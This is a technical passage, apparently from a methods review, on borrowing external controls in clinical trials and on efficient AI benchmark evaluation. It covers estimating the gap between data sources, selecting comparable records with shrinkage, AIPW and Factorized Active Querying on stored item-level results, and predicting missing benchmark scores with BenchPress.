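Dai and colleagues simulated studies with 400 to 1,200 patients, 1,000 external controls and up to 1,000 covariates, using a selection model of the wrong form. In eight of nine set-ups, the standard estimator's estimated variance was 1.5% to 8% higher with external controls than without. The actual variance across repeated simulations was up to 18% higher.

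Their remedy is to compute both estimates and average them:

combined estimate = a × (estimate with external controls) + (1 − a) × (trial-only estimate).

The combined estimate uses the weight a that minimises its estimated variance, which is calculated from the influence functions of the two estimates. In large samples, it is at least as precise as either estimate if one set of working models is right. In the simulations where the standard estimator lost precision, the combined estimate's variance was 97% to 100% of the trial-only estimate's. The method assumes exchangeability, so it does not protect against bias from incomparable data.

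The combined estimate can also perform poorly in small samples. With 400 patients, 1,000 covariates and every working model correct, its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 86% of the time, compared with 84% for the standard estimator with external controls and 90% for the trial-only estimate. The standard estimator's results varied just as much across simulations as the trial-only ones, although its estimated variance suggested a 15% gain from borrowing. With 1,200 patients and four covariates, all three methods had coverage near 95%. An evaluator with 100 runs should therefore adjust for a few well-chosen item features, such as difficulty and format, rather than hundreds of features extracted from the question text.

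### Estimating the gap between the sources

Two large diabetes trials show how borrowing can go wrong with data that seem well matched. TECOS tested sitagliptin and EXSCEL tested exenatide. Both had large placebo groups and counted heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. Liu and colleagues applied the same entry criteria to both trials, kept only countries that took part in both, and adjusted for many risk factors. They then analysed each trial with the other's placebo patients as external controls. The table gives the estimated change in the percentage of patients who had one of these events within a year, with 95% intervals.

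| Analysis | TECOS | EXSCEL |
|---|---|---|
| Trial only | −0.8 (−1.9 to 0.4) | −1.2 (−3.2 to 0.8) |
| External controls, assuming exchangeability | −1.2 (−2.3 to −0.1) | 0.5 (−0.9 to 2.0) |
| External controls, estimating a constant gap | −0.6 (−1.7 to 0.5) | −0.9 (−2.7 to 0.9) |

Assuming exchangeability made a non-significant result significant in TECOS and reversed the sign of the estimated effect in EXSCEL. A single difference in event rates between the two trials' placebo patients can explain both changes. External patients made up 29% of the controls in the TECOS analysis and 71% in the EXSCEL analysis. By the bias formula of Li and colleagues, the differences between the last two rows imply that the event rate was about 2 percentage points higher in EXSCEL's placebo patients than in similar TECOS patients. This gap is small for two separate trials, but larger than either estimated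 treatment effect.

The estimator that Liu and colleagues propose works as follows:

1. Using only control patients, predict each patient's outcome and data source from the covariates, and compute the prediction errors.
2. Regress the errors for the outcome on the errors for the source. The slope estimates the gap.
3. Add the gap to the external outcomes, and fit the baseline outcome model to both groups of controls.
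4. Put that model into the estimator that Li and colleagues use.

The analyst has to choose a functional form for the gap, such as a constant or a linear function of the covariates. If that form is correct, the estimate is consistent even without mean exchangeability.

In simulations, little precision is left after this correction. Each dataset had about 500 trial patients and 500 external controls. The table shows typical errors (root mean square) when the true effect was 0.4 and the external outcomes were 0.2 too low.

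| Concurrent controls | Trial only | Assuming no gap | Estimating a constant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 250 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| about 83 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| about 45 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| about 24 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Correcting for the gap removed the bias but improved on the trial-only analysis only when there were few concurrent controls. With 24 concurrent controls, the analysis that wrongly assumed no gap had the smallest typical error, as the break-even formula would suggest, but its intervals would have contained the true effect only about half the time. When the gap was 0.4, that analysis's typical error with 24 controls rose to 0.35.

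Assuming the wrong shape for the gap can also make estimates less precise than those from the trial alone. In another set of simulations, the gap varied with the covariates, but the analyst assumed it was constant. The estimates had little bias, but with 24 concurrent controls and the largest gap, their standard deviation was 0.30, compared with 0.24 for the trial-only analysis. For a benchmark, assuming a constant gap means assuming that a new harness changes the baseline's pass rate equally on short questions and long agentic tasks, which is unlikely.

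### Selecting comparable records

If only some of the external records are unsuitable, an analyst could try to leave those out. Yang, Li and Wu, in *Adaptive Data-Borrowing for Improving Treatment Effect Estimation using External Controls*, fit an outcome model to the concurrent controls and calculate how much its errors on those controls would change if they added a given external record. A small change suggests that the record is comparable. They rank the external records by this influence score and consider borrowing the best 10, the best 50 and so on. For each number, they estimate the squared bias plus the variance of the resulting estimate, and they choose the number with the smallest sum. They estimate the bias as the difference from the trial-only result.

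They tested the method on simulated trials with 300 treated patients, 100 concurrent controls and 800 external controls from a more varied population. In the linear simulation, borrowing all 800 external controls reduced the standard deviation from 0.108 to 0.091 but moved the estimate by 0.095. Borrowing the best 100 reduced the standard deviation to 0.084 and moved the estimate by 0.019. In a real job-training trial with 80 concurrent controls, borrowing the best 35 external records lowered the variance by about 6%.

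These results probably make the method look better than it is. Yang and colleagues measure bias against the trial-only estimate, which itself has errors, and their main results don't include coverage. In the linear simulation, borrowing ten records reduced the variance by 20%, whereas ten additional ordinary controls would have reduced it by about 7%. One likely reason is that the ranking tends to select records that happen to lie close to the fitted model, which makes the data look less noisy than they are.

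With pass/fail scores, this would be a serious problem. If the model predicts a 70% pass rate for some kind of item, a pass misses the prediction by 0.3 and a fail by 0.7. Passes therefore have lower influence scores, and the method borrows all of them before any of the fails. The borrowed records would then make easy items look easier than they are and hard items look harder. An evaluator could avoid this by accepting or rejecting whole batches, such as all of one tester's runs with a particular harness, without looking at individual results.

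### Modelling the shift and shrinking

*Beyond Exchangeability* (2026) proposes reweighting external records by outcome as well as covariates. Each control record gets a weight equal to the probability that a control with those covariates and that outcome came from the trial. If external outcomes tend to be too high, the highest ones get less weight. When the weights are correct, the estimate is consistent, and external data improve its precision even though the sources differ.

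The first experiment compares this estimator with several existing ones, three of which appear in the table. Each dataset had 500 trial patients and 1,000 external controls, and the true effect was 1. The average gap ranged from zero upwards. Each cell gives the coverage of the 95% interval, then the variance relative to the trial-only estimate.

| Estimator | No gap | Gap 0.12 | Gap 0.25 | Gap 0.5 | Gap 1 |
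|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-data estimator, assuming exchangeability | 95%, 0.67 | 80%, 0.65 | 40%, 0.68 | 3%, 0.72 | 0%, 1.01 |
| Adaptive selective borrowing | 94%, 0.72 | 83%, 0.90 | 72%, 1.64 | 92%, 1.17 | 95%, 1.00 |
| External data used only for predictions | 95%, 0.98 | 94%, 0.98 | 95%, 0.99 | 94%, 1.00 | 95%, 1.00 |
| Shift model, told the true gap | 95%, 0.67 | 95%, 0.65 | 96%, 0.67 | 95%, 0.68 | 95%, 0.77 |

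Adaptive selective borrowing, an earlier method, estimates the bias of each external record, shrinks these estimates with a penalty, and keeps only the records whose estimated bias reaches zero. With no gap, it kept 97.5% of the records and gained precision. With a gap of 0.75 or more, it kept almost none, so the external data neither helped nor did harm. With gaps between 0 and 0.75, its coverage fell to 72% and its variance was 64% higher than without external data.

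Using the external data only for predictions was safe at every gap but gained almost nothing. These patients had a single covariate, and 250 concurrent controls were enough to learn its effect on the outcome. Benchmarks suit this approach better because each item has its own past results.

The last row is a best case, because the shift model was given the size of the gap. When the analyst must estimate the shift from the same data and knows nothing about its form, the gain disappears. A separate validation sample that shows how the two sources differ restores some of the gain. In an experiment with 1,500 trial patients and 2,000 external controls, a validation sample as large as the whole dataset cut the variance by 20%, and one four times as large cut it by 29%. Full knowledge of the shift cut it by 36%.

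AI evaluators could use other models as a validation sample. If a testing organisation changed its harness and rescored ten earlier models under both versions, it would see how the change affected their scores. It could then correct an eleventh model's old scores, but only by assuming that the change affected that model in the same way.

To guard against a wrong shift model, the same work adds a shrinkage step. The final estimate starts at the trial-only result and moves towards the one with external controls by a fraction that depends on how well they agree. If T is the difference between the two estimates divided by its standard error, and N is the total number of records, the method multiplies the best fraction by

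1 / (1 + T⁴ / N^(1/3)).

In large samples, the shrunk estimate is consistent and at least as precise as the trial-only estimate, even if the shift model is wrong. In one test with a wrong shift model, 1,500 trial patients and a validation sample of 3,500, shrinkage raised the estimate's coverage from 79% to 94%.

### Why the guarantees fail at moderate gaps

Large-sample guarantees assume the gap stays fixed as the number of records grows. The standard error shrinks towards zero, so any real gap eventually becomes many standard errors wide and easy to recognise. But an actual study has only one sample size, and a gap of about one standard error at that size looks like chance.

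In the even-split example, with 50 new baseline runs and 400 external controls, the standard error of the gap is 7.5 points. The table shows the results of the shrinkage formula for this case, ignoring random variation in T.

| True gap | T | Share of the borrowing that remains | Remaining bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 points | 1 | 89% | 5.9 points |
| 15 points | 2 | 33% | 4.4 points |
| 30 points | 4 | 3% | 0.8 points |

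The shrinkage works well against a gap of 30 points, which the evaluator would probably have noticed anyway. With a gap of 7.5 points, it leaves almost all of the bias. An appendix to *Beyond Exchangeability* proves more generally that the shrinkage estimator's coverage falls below the stated level if the bias is comparable to the standard error, and that collecting more data does not help as long as the two stay comparable.

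The appendix also describes an alternative in which the analyst states the largest bias that seems plausible instead of trying to learn the gap from the data. The analyst borrows less when this limit is larger, and widens the interval to allow for the bias that remains. Coverage is then at least 95% whenever the true bias is within the limit. In the even-split example, the intervals would be as follows.

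| Largest gap allowed for | 95% interval, either side of the estimate |
|---|---|
| None (full borrowing) | 14.6 points |
| 5 points | 16.3 points |
| 7.5 points | 17.3 points |
| 10 points | 17.9 points |
| No limit (new study only) | 19.6 points |

Allowing for a 5-point gap thus keeps about two thirds of the reduction in interval width. The evaluator has to justify this limit with outside evidence, such as the effect of past harness changes. If the true gap is larger, the interval's stated coverage is no longer guaranteed. The appendix recommends reporting results for a range of limits so that readers can choose their own.

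### Concurrent controls in an AI evaluation

All of these safeguards, as proposed, need some new baseline runs. Liu and colleagues need them to estimate the gap, and Yang and colleagues need them to fit the model that ranks the external records. The estimators with a shrinkage or combination step need a trial-only estimate to fall back on, which a single-arm evaluation doesn't have.

A few baseline runs are not enough either. With ten baseline runs and 400 external controls, the standard error of the gap between the two groups is 16 points. A 15-point gap therefore gives a T of about 0.9, and the shrinkage rule keeps 91% of the borrowing. With 50 baseline runs, it would keep 33% for the same gap.

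Rerunning the old model on items with stored results makes the estimate of the gap precise enough to be useful. Most clinical trials have no equivalent step. Suppose the 400 stored results are for a random sample of the bank, the evaluator reruns 50 of those items, chosen at random, and 10% of the results change. The corrected baseline score then has a standard error of about 5 points, compared with 7 from 50 fresh items. If the other 50 runs go to the new model, the standard error of the difference between the models is 8.6 points, compared with 7.5 for full borrowing and 10 for the new study alone. Unlike full borrowing, this method does not assume that the old and new conditions are comparable.

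The evaluator needs continued access to the old model to rerun it, and developers sometimes withdraw models. The evaluator also needs the old model's stored results for each item, since a published average cannot be matched to reruns. When the baseline is people working without AI, reruns are rarely possible, so the concurrent controls have to be new participants.

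## Experiments on stored item-by-item results

AI researchers already know many models' true scores, so they can test corrected predictions in a way that clinical researchers rarely can. They take a table of every model's result on every item, treat some of the models as new, and hide most of those models' results. They then estimate each "new" model's bank score from its visible results and the earlier models' full results, and compare the estimate with the true score. Repeating this with different samples shows how large the errors usually are.

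The results depend heavily on which models the researchers treat as new. If they choose at random, the new models resemble the earlier ones. Splitting the models by release date or ability is more like testing the next frontier model.

### Eleven methods on 19 benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with between 83 and 448 models on each. The benchmarks ranged in size from 277 questions to the 50,000 images of ImageNet, an image classification test. In the first experiment, a random three quarters of the models served as earlier models and the rest as new ones. Each method could use only 50 results from each new model. The researchers repeated this 100 times per benchmark and recorded the average absolute error.

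In the second experiment, the weakest half of the models served as earlier models and the strongest 30% as new ones. The table gives average errors in percentage points.

| Method | How it works | Similar models, 50 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random sample | Averages the sampled results | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| AIPW | Predicts every item's result, then corrects the average with the sample | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
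| Regression on a random sample | Predicts the bank score directly from the sampled results | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Regression with a search | Tries 10,000 random samples and keeps the one that works best on earlier models | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Lasso | Regression with a penalty that drops all but the allowed number of items | 3.6 | 16.6 | 14.6 |
| Double optimisation | Adjusts the choice of items and their weights together | 3.0 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
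| Principal components | Fills in missing results from a few patterns shared by the models | 3.7 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| Anchor points, weighted | Runs one item from each group of similar items and weights it by group size | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Anchor points, predictor | Runs the same kind of items and predicts the results on the others | 3.6 | 13.4 | 11.2 |
| P-IRT | Predicts the other results from estimates of model ability and item difficulty | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
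| GP-IRT | Averages P-IRT with weighted anchor points | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |

With similar models, regression on a random sample reduced the error by 37% and AIPW by 30%. (These figures average the reductions on individual benchmarks, so they differ slightly from reductions calculated from the table.) Choosing items carefully, as many earlier methods relied on doing, added little. Searching through 10,000 samples lowered the regression's error only from 2.9 to 2.7 points.

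Regression on a random sample and AIPW both fit a regression, but they use different data points. In regression on a random sample, each earlier model is one data point, with its results on the 50 sampled items as the predictors and its bank score as the outcome. The fitted formula then converts the new model's 50 results into an estimate of its bank score. In AIPW's regression, described earlier, each of the 50 sampled items is one data point.

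### When every new model is stronger

On stronger models, the regression's error was 203% higher than the plain sample average's. Of the ten methods that use old results, only AIPW still beat the plain average overall. It had a lower error on 18 of the 19 benchmarks and reduced the error by 12.6% on average, about as much as testing 30% more items would.

The regression fails because it pulls unusual scores towards the earlier models' mean. Suppose the earlier models' true scores have a standard deviation of 7 points, and a sample of 50 items has a standard error of about 7 points. Among models like these, half of the variation in sample averages is noise, so the best formula moves each average halfway towards the mean. For a new model 20 points above that mean, the estimate will typically be 10 points too low. The method has no step that checks the formula against the new model's own results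 and corrects it.

Running 200 items instead of 50 helped the regression little. Its error fell from 13.6 to 11.1 points, while the plain average's fell from 4.6 to 2.0. At 200 items, the regression's error was 469% higher.

AIPW's advantage over the plain average also shrank, to 2.3% at 200 items. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to 200 items being a larger share of each bank. In theory, however, that share should not matter for the score on a fixed bank. Overfitting may be part of the cause. On seven of the benchmarks, the prediction rule used 224 earlier models as predictors but was fitted to only 200 results, and the same results were then used to correct it. Cross-fitting would guard against this, but the experiments did not use it.

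Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, reused much of this data and confirmed the pattern. Among similar models, they got smaller errors than earlier methods by choosing informative items that did not duplicate one another and fitting a more flexible regression. This suggests that item choice can matter more than Zhang and colleagues found, although the advantage disappeared when there were very few earlier models. When weaker models' results were used to predict stronger models' scores, a corrected estimator did best. Bowyer and colleagues' own method overestimated the weakest models and underestimated the strongest, and they advise against using its item subsets for models much better or worse than the earlier ones.

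### Measuring how alike two models are

To find out when old results help, Zhang and colleagues measured how closely each new model's passes and fails matched those of the earlier models. Two models with high scores agree on many items by chance, so the measure subtracts the agreement that their scores alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

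If the two models' scores are s and s′, the expected agreement is s·s′ + (1 − s)(1 − s′). The researchers average the similarity over all the earlier models.

Suppose a new model passes 80% of a bank and an earlier one passes 60%. If their results were unrelated, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of items. If they agree on 78%, their similarity is (0.78 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56) = 0.5. The highest possible similarity is 0.55, which occurs when the new model passes every item the earlier one passed and they agree on 80% of items. A model that improves enough is therefore dissimilar from its predecessors by this measure, whatever kinds of items it gains on.

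Scores near 0% or 100% are easier to estimate, so the researchers divided each model's error by the standard deviation of its item results before comparing errors with similarity. For almost every method except plain sampling, less similar models had larger errors. For regression on a random sample, the correlation between similarity and error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks. AIPW's errors also grew as similarity fell, in line with its variance formula.

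*Anchor Points* (2023), which introduced the two anchor-point methods in the table, had already reported that relationships among earlier models carried over poorly to some outliers. It recommends using earlier models from several families. It also reports that results on ten random items were nearly enough to identify the earlier model most like a new one, so an evaluator could roughly judge similarity before deciding how many more items to run.

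### Against twice as many random items

Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method beats a plain random sample of twice the size, even among similar models. The average errors they report support this for stronger models, where AIPW had an error of 4.0 points with 50 items and the plain average had 3.1 with 100. They do not support it for similar models, where the plain average had an error of 3.3 points with 100 items, three methods had errors between 2.7 and 3.0 with 50, and AIPW had 3.3 with 50. On ImageNet, AIPW with 50 images was more accurate on average than the plain average with 100, but less accurate for the models least like the earlier ones.

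Whether to double the sample therefore depends partly on price. At the $26.54 per task reported for Fable 5.2, another 50 runs would cost $1,327. AIPW costs almost nothing if the evaluator already has the earlier models' item-level results, but collecting them from scratch could cost far more than the extra runs.

Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, tested a wider range of 70 benchmarks, including ten for agents. They also tested several kinds of mismatch between earlier and new models, such as differences in score, model family or date. The methods that learned from historical results had no bias correction, and they did worse than plain random sampling in every case. When older models' results were used to predict newer models' scores, the plain average of a random sample had an error of 2.01 points, while the learned methods' errors ranged from 2.15 to 24.32.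 This may be partly because the main experiments gave the learned methods results from only five earlier models.

The same work explains why a random sample occasionally produces large errors for many models at once. If a tester runs all the models on the same items and the sample happens to be easy, nearly all the scores come out too high. With 100 items, scores near 50% and a correlation of 0.5 between models' results, the shared part of the error has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, and averaging over more models does not reduce it.

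Ling and colleagues reduce this shared error by using old results to choose the sample:

1. Run five existing models on a random pool of items, or take their stored results.
2. Draw 128 random subsets of the pool.
3. Keep the subset on which the five models' scores come closest to their scores on the whole pool.
4. Run the new model on that subset and report its plain average.

In the test on newer models, this lowered the error by 14%, from 2.01 to 1.73 points. AIPW uses the same information to correct for an easy sample. But picking the best of 128 subsets changes each item's chance of selection in a way that nobody calculates, so unlike AIPW, the method isn't guaranteed to be unbiased.

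### Factorized Active Querying

AIPW as Zhang and colleagues used it draws items uniformly. Factorized Active Querying (FAQ), the method of Wu and colleagues, chooses the next item in light of the answers so far. It does this with a factor model, which describes every model and every item by a short list of numbers. Model i has a list u_i and item j has a list v_j, each containing between 8 and 64 numbers. The predicted probability of a pass is

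p = 1 / (1 + e^(−u_i·v_j)),

where u_i·v_j means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. With two numbers each, a model with the list (2, 0.5) would have an 88% chance of passing an item with the list (1, 0) and a 62% chance on an item with (0, 1). The numbers might correspond to skills such as mathematics or reading, but the fitting procedure does not assign them meanings. It finds whatever numbers best reproduce the old results, and it can skip gaps in the table.

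For a new model, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Keep the item lists fixed, and start the new model's list at the average of the earlier models' lists, with an uncertainty that reflects how much those vary.
2. Predict the new model's chance of passing each item in the bank.
3. Give each item j a probability q_j of being the next one, and draw an item at random.
4. Run the new model on it and record the result z (1 or 0).
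5. Calculate this round's estimate, (average prediction over the bank) + (z − p_j)/(N·q_j), where N is the size of the bank.
6. Update the new model's list in light of the result, and return to step 2 until the runs are used up.
7. Average the estimates from all the rounds.

Early on, the selection probabilities in step 3 can favour items whose results would reveal most about the new model's abilities, as far as these affect the bank score. Later, they favour items whose outcome is hard to predict, in proportion to √(p(1 − p)). This rule is best when the predicted probabilities p are correct. The evaluator also spreads a fixed share of the selection probability, often 5%, evenly over the whole bank, so that every item has some chance of selection and no single result can receive an extreme weight.

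Suppose the average prediction for a bank of 10,000 items is 60%, and FAQ draws an item that had a predicted pass probability of 50% and twice the uniform chance of selection. If the model passes the item, that round's estimate is 60 + 50/2 = 85%. If it fails, the estimate is 60 − 50/2 = 35%. For an item with a predicted probability of 90% and half the uniform chance of selection, a pass gives 60 + 10/0.5 = 80% and a fail gives 60 − 90/0.5 = −120%. A single round's estimate can therefore fall far outside the range of 0 to 100%, but the average over many rounds is unbiased.

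The choice of items can add to the precision gained from predictions. Suppose half of the bank's items have a 50% chance of a pass, the other half have a 95% chance, and the evaluator knows this. With uniform draws, corrected predictions make 100 runs as precise as 134 without predictions. Drawing items with probability proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the item's chance of a pass, raises the 134 to 155.

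The variance formula for the confidence interval takes the average of the squared weighted errors from step 5 and subtracts an estimate of the squared average prediction error. It assumes that FAQ can draw the same item more than once. When Wu and colleagues did not allow repeats but kept the formulas the same, coverage was well below 95% at medium and large budgets.

### Results on newer models

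Wu and colleagues tested FAQ on results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models. They sorted about 4,400 models by release date, used the older 2,200 as history, and treated the newer 2,200 as new models. They used two item banks, MMLU-Pro with 12,032 questions and a combination of five benchmarks with 9,574 questions in total. They tried ten budgets, from 2.5% to 25% of each bank, and ran the whole procedure 100 times for each new model.

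With a complete history, FAQ's effective sample size was four to five times the number of runs. On MMLU-Pro, for example, 1,500 runs gave an interval as narrow as one from 7,515 uniformly sampled questions. FAQ's effective sample size was 1.8 to 2.4 times that of the best simpler method. The simpler methods used each question's average past pass rate as the prediction, or used no prediction. Wu and colleagues picked the best of them after seeing the test results, which favours the simpler methods.

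The paper's definition of uniform sampling may exaggerate the fourfold and fivefold savings. Its formula includes each question independently with equal probability and divides the number of passes by the planned number of runs, even if the actual number differs. This estimate is noisier than the ordinary sample average. When the sample is a small share of the bank, the estimate's variance is about θ/n, compared with θ(1 − θ)/n for the ordinary average, where θ is the true score and n is the number of runs. If Wu and colleagues used θ/n as their baseline, a fivefold gain for a model that scores 40% would be a threefold gain over the ordinary average. The comparison with the best simpler method depends much less on the choice of baseline.

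Average coverage was close to the intended 95% and fell short by less than one percentage point at the smallest budgets. An average can be good even if coverage is poor for particular models, so Wu and colleagues also plotted each model's coverage against its release date and its true score, using a budget of 7.5% of the bank. Neither plot showed a systematic pattern. Intervals for the most recent models, which were furthest from the history, were about as reliable as those for the other models.

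FAQ worked best when the evaluator could run less than about 10% of the bank. At larger budgets, an older adaptive method using the same predictions eventually gave narrower intervals. That method goes through the questions in a fixed order and decides whether to run each one, so it never repeats a question.

The published version of FAQ also runs one item at a time. This matters little for short questions, but at the 44 minutes per task reported for Fable 5.2, 100 consecutive runs would take about three days. An evaluator who draws all the items in advance can run them in parallel. FAQ handles only pass/fail results, and the evaluator has to tune its settings on held-out earlier models, which can require extra runs if those models' results are incomplete.

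### Gaps in the history, and no history at all

Few organisations have run every old model on every question, so Wu and colleagues deleted parts of the historical table and repeated the tests. With 12% to 42% of the entries left, FAQ still clearly outperformed the best simpler method. With only 0.1% left, or about two old results per question, FAQ kept a small advantage except at the two largest budgets.

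They also removed or corrupted parts of the five-benchmark bank's history. The table gives effective sample sizes as multiples of the number of runs, for budgets from 2.5% to 12.5% of the bank.

| Change to the history | New models tested | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Newest half of the earlier models removed | All 2,200 | 3.3 to 3.6 times |
| All fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and QwQ models removed | 321 models from that family | 2.5 to 3.6 times |
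| 5% of all old results reversed at random | All 2,200 | 3.9 to 4.4 times |

Coverage stayed within 0.6 percentage points of 95% in all three tests. Reversing 5% of the results made FAQ slightly more efficient than with clean data. Wu and colleagues suggest that the errors may have made its predictions less extreme, which would fit the earlier point that overconfident predictions reduce precision.

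Wu and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the evaluator has no old results for the benchmark, using the GPQA science questions. A language model converted the text of every question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each GPQA question, they found the eight MMLU-Pro questions with the most similar text and averaged their factor-model lists. FAQ's effective sample size was then up to 1.32 times the number of runs.

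Even this modest gain may not be real. GPQA questions have four possible answers, so a model that only guesses will answer about 25% correctly. At that score, the choice between the two variance formulas for uniform sampling alone accounts for a factor of 1.33. The researchers also used 443 other models to tune how FAQ selects GPQA questions, so the test did rely on some historical data.

### Why the gains differ so much

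AIPW's 12.6% reduction in error gives an effective sample size about 1.3 times the number of runs. That is far below FAQ's multiples of four and five, but the two experiments differed in almost every respect.

| | Zhang and colleagues, AIPW | Wu and colleagues, FAQ |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per new model | 50 to 200 | about 240 to 3,000 |
| Earlier models | about 40 to 340 | 2,200 |
| Choice of items | Uniform | Adapts to the answers so far |
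| New models | A random quarter, or the strongest 30% | The newer half by release date |
| Approximate effective sample size | 2.1 times with similar models and 1.3 times with stronger ones, at 50 items | 4 to 5 times |

FAQ has to estimate the new model's abilities from that model's own answers, so a larger budget helps. After several hundred answers, its predictions can be much better than those of a regression fitted to 50. Choosing hard-to-predict items then increases the gain.

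The earlier and new models also differed much less in the split by date than in the split by ability. Newer models on a public leaderboard are not necessarily better, and many are fine-tuned versions of base models that others had already fine-tuned. The Qwen2.5 and QwQ family, for instance, accounted for 131 of the earlier models and 321 of the new ones. In the split by ability, every new model outscored every earlier one, and the researchers left out the fifth of the models that scored in between.

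FAQ's results show the same dependence on similarity. Wu and colleagues divided the new models into four groups according to how well the factor model predicted their results without using any of their answers. In the best-predicted group, the predictions were right on 80% of questions, and the effective sample size was 5.4 times the number of runs. In the worst-predicted group, they were right on 66%, and the effective sample size was 2.6 times the number of runs. The experiments did not include a split in which every new model was stronger than all the earlier ones, so nobody knows how far the gain would fall in that case.

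The split by ability more closely matches the situation of an evaluator with 100 runs and a new frontier model. Its results suggest planning for the precision of about 130 random items, or a standard error of 4.4 points instead of 5. A fourfold gain would reduce the error to 2.5 points, but expecting that from 100 runs would be optimistic. Evaluators who already have a table of old results can get a better forecast without any new runs by repeating the split by ability on their own benchmark, treating their strongest existing models as new and using 100 items for each.

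## Tests on published scores of newly released models

All the methods so far need at least a few runs of the new model on the target benchmark. When nobody has run it there, the only evidence is its scores on other benchmarks and earlier models' scores on both the target benchmark and the others. The prediction's accuracy then depends on whether relations that held among earlier models and benchmarks also hold for the new model. Without the new model's results on a random sample of the target benchmark, nothing can correct a bad prediction.

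### Filling in a table of scores

BenchPress, a program by Zeng and Papailiopoulos, predicts the missing scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Their May 2026 table covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks, and 23% of its cells contain a published score. Each score is for a whole benchmark, so the method doesn't need results on individual test items.

BenchPress assumes that a few numbers per model and per benchmark account for most of the table. It works as follows:

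1. Convert each percentage score s to log(s/(100 − s)), known as the logit scale. This spreads out scores near 0% and 100%. A score of 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes 1, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6.
2. Rescale each benchmark's column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Predict each missing entry as the model's average, plus the benchmark's average, minus the overall average, plus a correction u·v. As in FAQ's factor model, u and v are lists of numbers fitted to the known scores, but here v describes a whole benchmark, each list has only two numbers, and the fit includes a penalty on large values.
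4. Convert the predictions back to percentages.

Suppose earlier models average 0 on the logit scale for the target benchmark, with a standard deviation of 1, and a new model scores one standard deviation above average on the benchmarks it has run. Without the correction u·v, its predicted score is 73%. If the target benchmark tests coding and the model is unusually good at coding, u·v might be 0.3, which raises the prediction to 79%.

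Because each list has two numbers, the correction has rank 2. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose this rank because it gave the smallest errors on scores they had hidden, even when they removed the newest 17 models and predicted each one from older models and part of its own results. They also report that two components explain over 90% of the variation in parts of the table with no gaps. This is weaker evidence because those parts are small. The part with 13 benchmarks has only six models, and five components would completely explain any table with six models.

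They hid some of each model's scores at random and predicted them with a median error of 4.6 percentage points, compared with about 10 when predicting the benchmark's average. The median error was 4.4 points on an August 2026 version of the table, which had 129 models and 253 benchmarks. They also asked GPT-5.5 to predict the hidden scores using the scores of five similar models. Its median error was 4.7 points without the names of the models and benchmarks, and 3.5 with them. GPT-5.5 may have done better with the names partly because it had memorised published scores.

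Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, trained a neural network on artificial tables to fill gaps in any kind of table, not just benchmark results. The network was more accurate than a standard regression method on two collections of benchmark results, including an earlier BenchPress table, and less accurate on two others.

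### Predicting later models from earlier ones

Hiding scores at random makes the task too easy, because the table still contains models released after the one whose scores are missing. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore ran a stricter test on 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to GPT-5.1 in November 2025. For each, they fitted BenchPress only to models released earlier, gave it one, five or ten of the new model's scores, and used it to predict the rest.

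The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. However, these medians include the known scores as predictions with zero error, so part of the improvement comes simply from adding more zeros.

Grok 3 Beta, which has 21 published scores, shows how much this can matter. With ten scores revealed, ten of the 21 errors are zero, so the median error is the smallest of the 11 real prediction errors, reported as 0.5 points. The reported median error is 5.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is much less affected because it has 79 published scores.

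The table below adjusts for the zeros in a model with 34 published scores, the median among the 27 models. The last column is approximate because it assumes that prediction errors follow a bell curve or a distribution with somewhat heavier tails.

| Scores revealed | Reported median error | Share of real prediction errors below that figure | Approximate median of the real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
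| 1 | 9.2 points | 50% | 9 points |
| 5 | 4.8 points | 43% | 6 points |
| 10 | 2.6 points | 31% | 4 to 5 points |

The first few scores still help a great deal, but going from five to ten probably lowers the typical error by one or two points instead of halving it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report a median error of 3.93 points when they run five well-chosen benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, and predict all the others, but the same zeros make this result look better than it is. They also chose those five using the same table on which they measured the error, and they warn against reading the figure as a forecast for new data.

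The release-date test can only hide published scores, so it gives no direct evidence about benchmarks that a developer ran but left out of the announcement. If developers tend to omit weak results, predictions for the missing benchmarks will tend to be too high. The test also doesn't isolate cases where a new model is far ahead of every other model in the table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos consider a different method more suitable for predicting a stronger model's scores from weaker models alone. It summarises each model's general ability from a fixed set of standard benchmarks and extrapolates from that.

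### Which models are hard to predict

Prediction error varied about 40-fold between the 84 models. The median percentage error was below 15% of the true score for 74 models, and the other ten formed a long tail of larger errors. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that the overall median error applies to the next release.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed data to see what affected the prediction errors. Predictions got worse when they removed every model whose scores had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the target model's. Removing all models from the target's developer had no clear effect. Models with a similar pattern of strengths therefore improve predictions, whoever made them. This agrees with the item-level experiments, where errors grew as new models became less like earlier ones.

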